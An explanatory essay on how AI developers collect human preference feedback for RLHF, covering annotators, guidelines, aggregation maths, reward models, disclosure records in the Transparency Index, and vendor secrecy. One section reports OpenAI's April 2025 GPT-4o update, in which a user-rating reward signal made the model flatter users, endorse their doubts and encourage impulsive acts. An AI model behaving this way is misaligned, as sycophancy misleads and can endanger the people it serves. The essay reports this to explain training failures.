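# Why AI developers publish little about how they collect human feedback, and what disclosure would gain and cost

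## How human judgements become a training signal

A chatbot such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has commissioned human feedback for the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example in his RLHF Book. An untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, supplied the right name and then continued with loosely related scraps of web text. A model with further training named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

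Part of that further training is preference training, in which developers adjust a model to produce the kind of answers people judged better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed that a machine could infer its goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Comparisons are practical because most people can say which of two replies is more tactful, even though nobody can write down a formula for a tactful reply.

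As of 2026, developers use three methods after the initial training. They train models to imitate sample answers, to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and to produce answers that people prefer. This third method, preference training, covers much of what the other two don't, including tone, tact, style, and other matters with no set answer to check against. The choice of whose judgements to collect therefore matters most in preference training.

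Developers publish their finished models' scores, and often the rules they want the models to follow. They seldom say who judged the models' responses, what instructions the judges received, how often the judges disagreed or who settled the disputes. Following a single prompt through the whole procedure makes these gaps easier to see.

### One prompt, two answers

Take a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The RLHF Book sets two replies side by side. Answer A sympathises, suggests one quick practice run, advises picking the one or two points that matter most, and recommends rest over cramming. Answer B says the user will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. Neither is wrong. (Lambert uses the pair to illustrate style; the votes on it below are invented.)

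Developers can draw prompts like that one from customers, their own staff, or annotators (the people they pay to write, compare or grade model answers). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using customers' prompts implicitly trained the model towards what those customers valued. The developer decides the mix, and if most of the prompts are coding questions, the chatbot will learn little from the comparisons about frightened speakers.

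The model then writes two answers and an annotator compares them. The annotator often comes through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators for AI developers. The developer tells the vendor what sort of people it wants.

Annotators work from annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better answer. The developer and vendor agree on these before work begins, and the wording can change which answer is chosen. Annotators told to value brevity are more likely to choose B, while those told to value warmth are more likely to choose A. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the wording can also subtly change the kind of judgement annotators make. The question "Which best fits company policy?" invites them to guess what the developer wants, whereas asking whether most people would find an answer offensive makes them informants about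 public opinion.

Developers also choose the scale on which annotators record their judgements. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which runs from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other and allows no tie. For training, Anthropic reduced each judgement to a win or loss. An annotator who finds answer A slightly kinder and one who finds answer B insulting are therefore both recorded as choosing A and rejecting B. Preference data consist of such records over many prompts.

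### Checking and overruling the annotator

Someone may check the record before it reaches any model. *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), a course outline on labelling work, lists the usual tools: entry exams, control tasks hidden among the real ones, assigning several people to the same item, and audits by experienced annotators or subject experts. Managers at the vendor run some of these checks, and the developer's researchers run others.

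Preferences are harder to check because a control task needs a correct answer, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) identifies the lack of one as a central difficulty in judging this kind of work. The checker can instead look at the agreement rate, which is how often two people judging the same item give the same judgement, or compare the annotator's choices with answers that the developer's own staff wrote down in advance. If the work falls short, managers can retrain the annotator or drop the labels. A reviewer can also change the label, so that our annotator's "B" becomes "A". Expert audits are common in labelling work generally. We infer from that practice that reviewers at the big chatbot developers rewrite preference labels in this way, but how often they do it is unclear.

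Coyne argues that whether a reviewer is entitled to overrule an annotator depends on what the annotators are for, which designers rarely spell out. Annotators may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves, in which case a designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it. A developer might instead have hired them as a source of evidence, about facts or about what a community thinks, and it would then be irrational to ignore a judgement merely because it was unwelcome. Or annotators may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose verdict binds the developer. Overruling them then looks much like annulling a vote. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority, which requires a random or representative group and a developer that has consented to be bound. The same correction can therefore be routine in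 one project and an abuse in another, and the corrected record looks identical in both.

### From votes to scores

Suppose 100 annotators judge the pair and 60 prefer A. The number is large only to make the arithmetic easy to see. Real projects seldom pay for so many opinions on one item. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons, to save money.

The judgements go into a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to give any answer a score. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength, and A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course, rewrites each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula becomes:

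P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102.

Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

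For the hundred judgements, write d for the gap rA − rB. The total loss is 60 × ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 40 × ln(1 + exp(d)). A larger gap lowers the first term and raises the second, and the sum is smallest where the predicted probability of preferring A is exactly 0.6. That gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Had 90 of the hundred preferred A, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.2. (A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it would not hit these values exactly.)

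All of this assumes that the developer kept all hundred votes. The developer's engineers choose the aggregation rule, which turns several people's judgements into one label or score. Under majority rule the hundred votes become one record, "A chosen", and the figure of 0.405 is lost. Nothing in that record limits the gap between the scores. The loss on this pair keeps falling as the scores move apart, and only the rest of the data and the engineers' decision to end training stop them. If the label instead comes from one annotator picked at random from the hundred, there is a 40 per cent chance that the record is "B chosen". The same people with the same opinions can therefore produce quite different signals. Coyne thinks a yes-or-no label suits a project whose annotators stand in for the designers, since disagreement there is just noise. Percentages fit better when the aim is to measure the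 spread of opinion in a community.

Even the careful version loses information. A gap of 0.405 fits two publics equally well: one in which six people in ten firmly want sympathy and four firmly want bluntness, and one in which everyone is close to indifferent. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

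### From scores to a chatbot that people use

In the last stage of training, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this process finds odd text that scores well without being a good answer, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the model they started with. An engineer sets the weight of that penalty, usually written β.

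The value of β strongly affects how often users see each answer. Suppose the chatbot can give the nervous speaker only answer A or answer B, and begins by giving each half the time. Training maximises the average score minus β times the drift penalty, which is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting odds of A over B are exp(0.405/β), where 0.405 is the gap between the two answers' scores. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to one and the chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of annotators who preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to one and the chatbot gives A about 98 per cent of the time. Users would then almost never see the blunt answer that 40 per cent of annotators preferred, although no annotator decided this. Real training is messier than a choice between two fixed answers, but a weak penalty generally has the same effect of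 turning a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour.

Some developers use direct preference optimization, a method from 2023 that trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. As Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, it has the same objective as training with a reward model, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage. Developers still face the same choices about prompts, people and guidelines.

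Not every judgement comes from a paid annotator. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparison instead of a person. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documentation, describes a growing reliance on data generated by models, whose prompts include the developer's stated objectives, which people still write. According to Lambert, it is unknown how developers of the latest chatbots divide the work between human and AI feedback.

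Users also provide feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what training on this feedback can do. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, which its staff choose and weight. In April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited such behaviour.

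Releasing the update was also a human decision. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, launched the update, and began to reverse it within days. It has since said that launching was the wrong call. OpenAI gave this account after the failure became public, and did not identify who inside the company made the decision.

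At every step from the choice of prompts to the release, people make decisions that the mathematics takes as given. Together, these decisions form the social process behind the training signal.

### Buying judgements from a vendor

A real project is a purchase with a deadline, and its steps follow one another less neatly than they do on paper. The best public description of such a project is in Lambert's chapter, though it is one practitioner's account, and he warns that large contracts can look quite different.

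The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics or coding, weeks ahead. The contract may limit release of the results. After signing it, the two sides negotiate the instructions, which grow into long documents full of corner cases and priorities.

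The vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert's example runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, which he counts as a smaller contract. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, as the buyer inspects the data and the two sides narrow the goals and the method. The buyer can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because the quality is poor. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. But a team doing this for the first time may reach the final weeks without seeing any improvement, and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never make it into a finished model.

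Developers have a technical reason to collect comparisons quickly. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a dataset becomes less useful as the model changes. A buyer who discovers in week five that the guidelines were unclear can't simply take a few months to rethink them and start again.

Revisions to the guidelines and discarded batches affect what a developer could later disclose. A project's guidelines may go through several drafts, and the final dataset may contain little work from the annotators who used the first one. When a buyer discards a batch for poor quality, it is also deciding whose judgements count. Those annotators may have been careless, or they may have read an ambiguous instruction in a way the buyer had not foreseen, and only the people running the project can know which.

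### Rules, data, process and results

A developer could publish four different things about all this, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The rules are the developer's account of how its model should behave. A behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a published statement of these rules. For the nervous speaker, a policy might call for encouragement without flattery. The data are the comparisons: the prompt, the two answers, and the mark showing that A won. The results are measurements of the finished model, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard test) or the share of comparisons in which people prefer it to last year's version.

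Process disclosure means publishing how human judgements were collected and turned into training data: who the annotators were, what their guidelines said, how often they disagreed, whether a reviewer changed any labels, how a 60–40 split became one record, and which batches the buyer rejected. Annotation guidelines are part of the process because they govern the annotators' work, while a behaviour policy governs the model's, and the two can differ. Lambert notes that outsiders normally don't see the guidelines.

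A developer can publish any one of these and withhold the others. Someone who downloads the data and finds "A chosen, B rejected" cannot tell whether the verdict was unanimous, narrow or a reviewer's correction. A good benchmark score reveals little about how the developer treated the forty people who preferred B. As for the rules, Lambert complains that the Model Spec documents intended behaviour while the path from the data to actual behaviour stays largely unaudited. At the time of the GPT-4o update, the public Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but readers could not learn from it that a thumbs-up signal had gone into the training mix or that some testers had doubts. OpenAI disclosed both a week after the launch and conceded that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

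## What developers have published and what they leave out

The fullest accounts of how AI developers collected human feedback date from 2020 to 2023 and cover models that are long obsolete. In them, developers described their annotators, explained the instructions and counted at least some of the disagreements. Developers' more recent documents contain much less of this.

### The early papers

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for disclosure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, described how they recruited and supervised their annotators, and released the annotators' comparisons of summaries. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. The researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. Summarising a Reddit post is a much narrower task than answering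 whatever a chatbot's users might ask.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues took on the wider job, hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The rough pass marks were 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' own flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers acknowledge that their final choice was subjective.

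OpenAI therefore chose its contractors partly for how well they agreed with its staff. Once hired, they agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. If screening makes people's judgements more alike, the screened group should have had the higher rate. Ouyang and colleagues call the rates "quite high" and don't explain the gap. Most comparisons had only one label, so the 72.6 per cent must come from the minority that had more, which may not have been typical.

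An agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs of answers. Suppose annotators split in the same proportions on every pair, with a share p on one side. Ignoring ties, two annotators picked at random would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a rate of 72.6 per cent means a split of about 84 to 16. (The 60–40 split over the nervous speaker would give 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.) With an 84–16 split on every pair, nearly every label would reflect a clear majority. But the rate would be almost the same if annotators were unanimous on 45 per cent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and then more than half the labels would be arbitrary. OpenAI published only one overall rate for each group, which is consistent with either pattern.

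The researchers tested whether their reward model had learned only the quirks of particular annotators. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from. The small drop suggests that replacing one OpenAI contractor with another would matter little, but it is little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI would not have hired.

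Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Nearly nine in ten thought the pay was fair, though satisfied contractors may have been more likely to reply.

The account of the instructions is franker than most, but easy to misread. Ouyang and colleagues printed a long excerpt from the guidelines for their final evaluations, with definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and advice on trading one against another. For most tasks, these guidelines rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas annotators labelling the training data put helpfulness first. If a user asked for something dangerous, an annotator producing training data had reason to prefer an answer that complied, while an annotator grading the finished model had reason to prefer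 one that refused. Anyone who took the printed excerpt for the training rules would therefore have the priorities backwards. Outsiders know about the difference only because the researchers state it openly.

The researchers also revised the instructions during the project when they found confusing or inconsistent passages. For a time, annotators had to flag potentially harmful answers, but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They also told annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

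The paper partly explains who settled hard cases. Researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and they conclude that the model was aligned to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. Annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The interface encouraged them to mark answers of similar quality as ties. The researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model, so it was not trained on cases in which an annotator could not choose.

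Anthropic's counterpart was *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers later found that the workers' choices matched their own only about 63 per cent of the time. They published this unflattering figure and released the workers' comparisons. Looser instructions may let judgements drift this far from the developer's, though the figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6 per cent, which measures how often contractors agreed with each other.

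Meta worked on a much larger scale, collecting more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023). Its annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. An appendix describes their instructions and the tests they had to pass. Meta reported agreement statistics for the people who evaluated the finished model, but it did not release the comparisons it had collected for training.

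### What replaced them

When developers release a new model, they now usually document it in a system card, which deals mainly with the model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions human trainers in a list of data sources. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) states that the company engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers and test for safety, and that it uses only platforms that share its standards on fair pay. Neither card gives the number of annotators, their guidelines, their agreement rate or the vendors' names. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

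The Index is the broadest attempt to measure such gaps. Its researchers, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, score companies on 100 indicators, awarding one point for each specified piece of information a company has disclosed. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents.

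Wan and colleagues had two researchers independently score each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 89.4 per cent and discussed the remaining 138 until they reached a consensus. The team then sent the scores to the companies, and scores rose by an average of nearly ten points, mostly because of the companies' corrections and new disclosures. Judging whether a company has disclosed a fact is easier than judging whether a reply is tactful, so nobody should expect a chatbot developer to match this agreement rate. But Wan and colleagues needed only a few sentences to report who judged, which criteria they used, how often they disagreed and how they resolved their disagreements.

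The average company scored 40.69 out of 100. On the two topics most closely related to human feedback, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for data acquisition, which concerns where training data came from, and 67 per cent for behaviour policy. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages into points.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Behaviour policy (of 4) |
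|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 3 |

Three companies that sell mainly to businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, raise the first average considerably. The other ten, which include the developers of all the best-known chatbots, earned 15 per cent of the points for data acquisition and about 63 per cent for behaviour policy.

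### What the scores can and cannot show

Only three of the twelve data-acquisition indicators concern people a developer commissions to produce data. They cover the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions those sources received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The other nine cover topics such as web crawling, licensed text and model-generated data. "Human-generated data" is also broader than preference data, since it includes the sample answers that annotators write.

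The totals still limit what some companies can have earned on these three indicators. xAI, Mistral and the image-model company Midjourney scored nothing for data acquisition, so they earned none of the three points. OpenAI scored one point, so it earned at most one of the three. AI21 Labs missed one of the twelve indicators, so it met at least two of the three. The totals for Anthropic, Google and Meta are consistent with several different scores on the three.

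IBM met all three. But the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) records IBM's statement that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data". IBM still received the point for disclosing its instructions, although by its own account it had no workers to instruct. Similarly, in 2024 several companies provided new information about human labour by clarifying that they used none.

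These points have some value, because a customer learns something from hearing that IBM commissioned no such work. But the answer covers only data acquired specifically for building the model, so a developer could give it truthfully after training on comparisons that someone else had collected and published. A perfect score earned this way also isn't evidence that a company with thousands of annotators could easily describe them.

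The researchers also generally award the point when a contract prevents a company from disclosing something, provided the company is clear about the obligation. A developer whose vendor insisted on secrecy could therefore have gained credit by saying so. The big developers more often just acknowledged that they don't disclose the information. Amazon did this for 33 of the 100 indicators and Google for 30, while Anthropic repeated the same sentence calling the information proprietary for 27.

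A developer could score 100 out of 100 on the Index and still leave most of the process undisclosed. None of the Index's published definitions mentions agreement rates, aggregation, reviewers who change labels, or rejected batches. The closest are the three on data processing, which cover how a company turns the data it acquires into the data it trains on. A full answer to those might explain how a 60–40 split became a single record, but a company could also satisfy them by describing how it filters web pages. The Index is good evidence that developers disclose little about where their data come from, but only indirect evidence about how they handle disagreement, because it doesn't specifically require them to report that.

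The average score also does not reliably measure the trend. It fell from 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI published an article about the drop under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, although the article points out that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter because they had concluded that earlier editions rewarded disclosures of no use to anyone.

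According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports can reveal things that outsiders would never find, and they scored about twice as high on average as the rest. They may have been more open to begin with. On six indicators that relied on information that was already public, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the overall one, so some of the other companies' apparent secrecy probably reflects their refusal to submit reports.

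Meta's record on one question is better evidence of a retreat. The researchers gave the company credit for disclosing its instructions for creating data when they assessed Llama 2, but not when they assessed Llama 4. Meta's overall score fell from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues infer that reversals of this kind are connected to the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market, though Meta has not given this as a reason.

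### Rules for the model, and rules for the annotators

Behaviour policies are the one area of this record where developers now publish more than they used to. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and has sought the public's views on it, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Even xAI, which scored zero for data acquisition in the Index, scored three out of four for behaviour policy. Two of the four indicators cover the behaviours a company permits or prohibits and the style of response it wants. The other two cover the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation starts and whether users can see its intermediate reasoning, so a high score doesn't only measure how well a company has explained its rules.

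In a behaviour policy, a company explains how it wants its model to act when helpfulness and caution conflict, which the early papers largely left open. Customers can then check whether the product follows the policy. In that respect, someone using a chatbot today knows more than someone who used OpenAI's models in 2022.

Outsiders don't know how the policy reaches annotators. Guidelines have to tell them how to apply a general principle when choosing between two particular answers, and which principle takes priority when both answers fall short. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the priorities they gave annotators between training and evaluation in the same project. Some guidelines have leaked, but rarely with their date, later revisions or any indication of which model they helped train.

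### Why open models do not fill the gap

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model does. Researchers can then study the model closely and retrain it. These developers also disclose more on average, but releasing weights does not guarantee equal openness about feedback. In the Index, the five developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones in every broad area, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half of the table. Only IBM released the code that would let others both train and run its model.

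Model weights are a poor substitute for the missing information because they result from all the training combined, and nobody can recover the annotators' votes from them.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Many open projects rely on AI feedback because a small team can generate comparisons with a model at a fraction of the price of hiring people. These teams may disclose their work thoroughly, publishing every comparison and the exact prompt they gave the judging model, but the data contain no human disagreement because no humans made the comparisons. Any human judgements that shaped the judging model were often collected by a commercial developer that has not described them.

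The chipmaker NVIDIA comes closest to being an exception, with a series of datasets called HelpSteer. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA hired annotators through Scale AI and released about 10,000 pairs of answers under a licence that allows commercial use. At least three people rated each answer for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and NVIDIA brought in more when their ratings were far apart. The researchers published their guidelines, their agreement statistics and their rule for combining the ratings. NVIDIA later released individual annotators' ratings, so outsiders can see which answers people disagreed about and try a different rule.

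HelpSteer2 therefore covers nearly everything that system cards omit, and a large company produced it with a commercial vendor, which is evidence that disclosure on this scale is possible. It is weaker evidence about what a chatbot developer would lose by doing the same, because NVIDIA designed the dataset for release from the start and makes most of its money selling chips that other companies use to train models. NVIDIA's own language models also learn from a lot of other data, much of it generated by models, so even HelpSteer doesn't document all the feedback behind a finished chatbot.

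Peer review can also reveal details, since referees can demand information that a company would not volunteer. But developers seldom submit papers on their main models to journals. DeepSeek did so for R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The company posted a first account in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed version that September, with the referees' reports. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek's researchers added information about the training data and safety.

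The published version gives considerably more detail about preferences than the first account did. The reward model for helpfulness learned from about 66,000 pairs of answers, which another DeepSeek model compared. It judged each pair several times, with the order of the answers varied so that their position would not affect the result. A second reward model, for safety, learned from about 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. But most of the additional detail on preferences describes AI feedback, so R1 was a weak test of whether referees could get a developer to describe its human annotators and their disagreements.

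## Competition and contracts as reasons for secrecy

When companies explain at all why they keep their feedback process private, they usually point to competition. Anthropic's repeated answer to the Transparency Index, that the information is proprietary, asserts ownership without explaining what would go wrong if others saw it. The reasoning behind such an answer is easy enough to reconstruct. It has three premises:

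1. A developer's way of collecting human feedback gives it an advantage over its rivals.
2. Publishing the method would hand that advantage to them.
3. The developer would lose more from this than it would gain from being open.

OpenAI has come closest to publicly making the case for secrecy. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it declined to describe the model's size, hardware, dataset construction or training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had described their annotators and printed part of their guidelines.

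OpenAI's explanation was a single sentence covering everything from hardware to training, so readers cannot tell how far either reason, competition or safety, applied to human feedback. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could misbehave where annotators had received underspecified instructions, but it did not publish those instructions. It planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

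### What a collection method is worth

Developers' spending suggests that they value human data. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. By 2025, a single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). At that price, the $500,000 contract in Lambert's example would buy only 5,000 annotations. A developer that already knows which comparisons improve a model can save a lot of money, and it will have learned some of this from batches it paid for and discarded.

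Heavy spending shows that the data are valuable, but not necessarily that the method is. The prices developers pay for exclusivity are better evidence. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American developers may pay up to four or five times as much for exclusive products, partly to keep their training recipes confidential. These products are reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model practises a task such as making slides and is rewarded according to a grading rubric. Vendors often hire experts to write the rubrics, which makes them somewhat similar to annotation guidelines. But ChinaTalk gives no such figure for preference data, and some of the premium is for keeping the product itself from rivals, however much they know about how it was made.

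Some parts of the process also probably give a developer more of an advantage than others. Guidelines contain corner cases and priorities that the developer may have worked out at some expense, and the mix of prompts shows which skills it is trying to improve. The rate at which annotators agree would probably be much less useful to a rival.

### What customers feared when Meta bought into Scale AI

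Customers often show data vendors proprietary data and prototype products. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers then had a competitor as part-owner of their supplier.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company that year. Reuters reported within days that Google planned to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. Five unnamed sources said Meta's rivals feared that working with Scale would expose their research priorities and road map. Google and Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond, so the companies did not confirm this account of their motives. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data.

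OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence than it appears. According to a company spokesperson cited in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and just after the deal OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the work would continue. Google had also been looking for a wider range of suppliers for over a year, though it sought to move all its key contracts only after the deal. The people who spoke most openly about secrecy ran competing vendors. The head of Turing called neutrality "essential", and the head of Labelbox expected the company to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from customers leaving Scale.

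Even so, Google's reaction suggests that vendors see something sensitive. How much of this a published account would reveal depends partly on when it appears. A vendor handling a sudden order for thousands of comparisons of legal answers can guess that its customer is preparing a legal product, perhaps months before the launch. Someone who reads about the order after the launch learns much less. The fears Reuters reported are therefore a good reason to withhold details of current projects, but a weaker reason to withhold details of finished ones.

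### The Mercor breach

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was among the companies that gained business as OpenAI moved away from Scale. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Established outlets confirmed the breach, but not the theft of any developer's methods. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cited "unconfirmed reports" that customers' datasets and secret projects may have been exposed. Mercor did not say whether anyone had accessed customers' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training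 secrets at risk* (2026), relying on WIRED's reporting, said that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and that the breach might have exposed labelling protocols, criteria for selecting data and training strategies. OpenAI was investigating but carried on with its projects.

The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, also lists what the hackers reportedly took: 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Those items account for all of the roughly four terabytes reported stolen, and none of them is obviously a customer's training method. But guidelines are mostly text, so any of the three could contain thousands of pages of them without being noticeably larger.

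Meta had not returned by July. Even so, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information, put Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, up 70 per cent, with about 91 per cent of it coming from companies that build AI models. In June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Its customers as a whole were therefore buying more after the breach than before it. They may have learned privately that nothing important had leaked, or decided that the data were worth the risk. Meta's decision suggests that at least one developer took the danger seriously, though Meta has not publicly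 given its reasons and could also have paused because personal data were stolen.

### What rivals already learn from shared vendors

Some of a developer's know-how already reaches rivals through its suppliers, so publishing it would tell them less that is new. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. A vendor bound by an exclusive contract can't sell the same product twice, but ChinaTalk points out that its staff can still avoid repeating their mistakes when they build something similar for the next customer. Surge AI, a vendor, has advertised environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

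Mercor plans to open an Asian office to attract more clients, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (in Russian) that Mercor's chief executive has denied helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. However, vendors can pass on experience without sharing anyone's documents, and a customer would find this hard to prevent.

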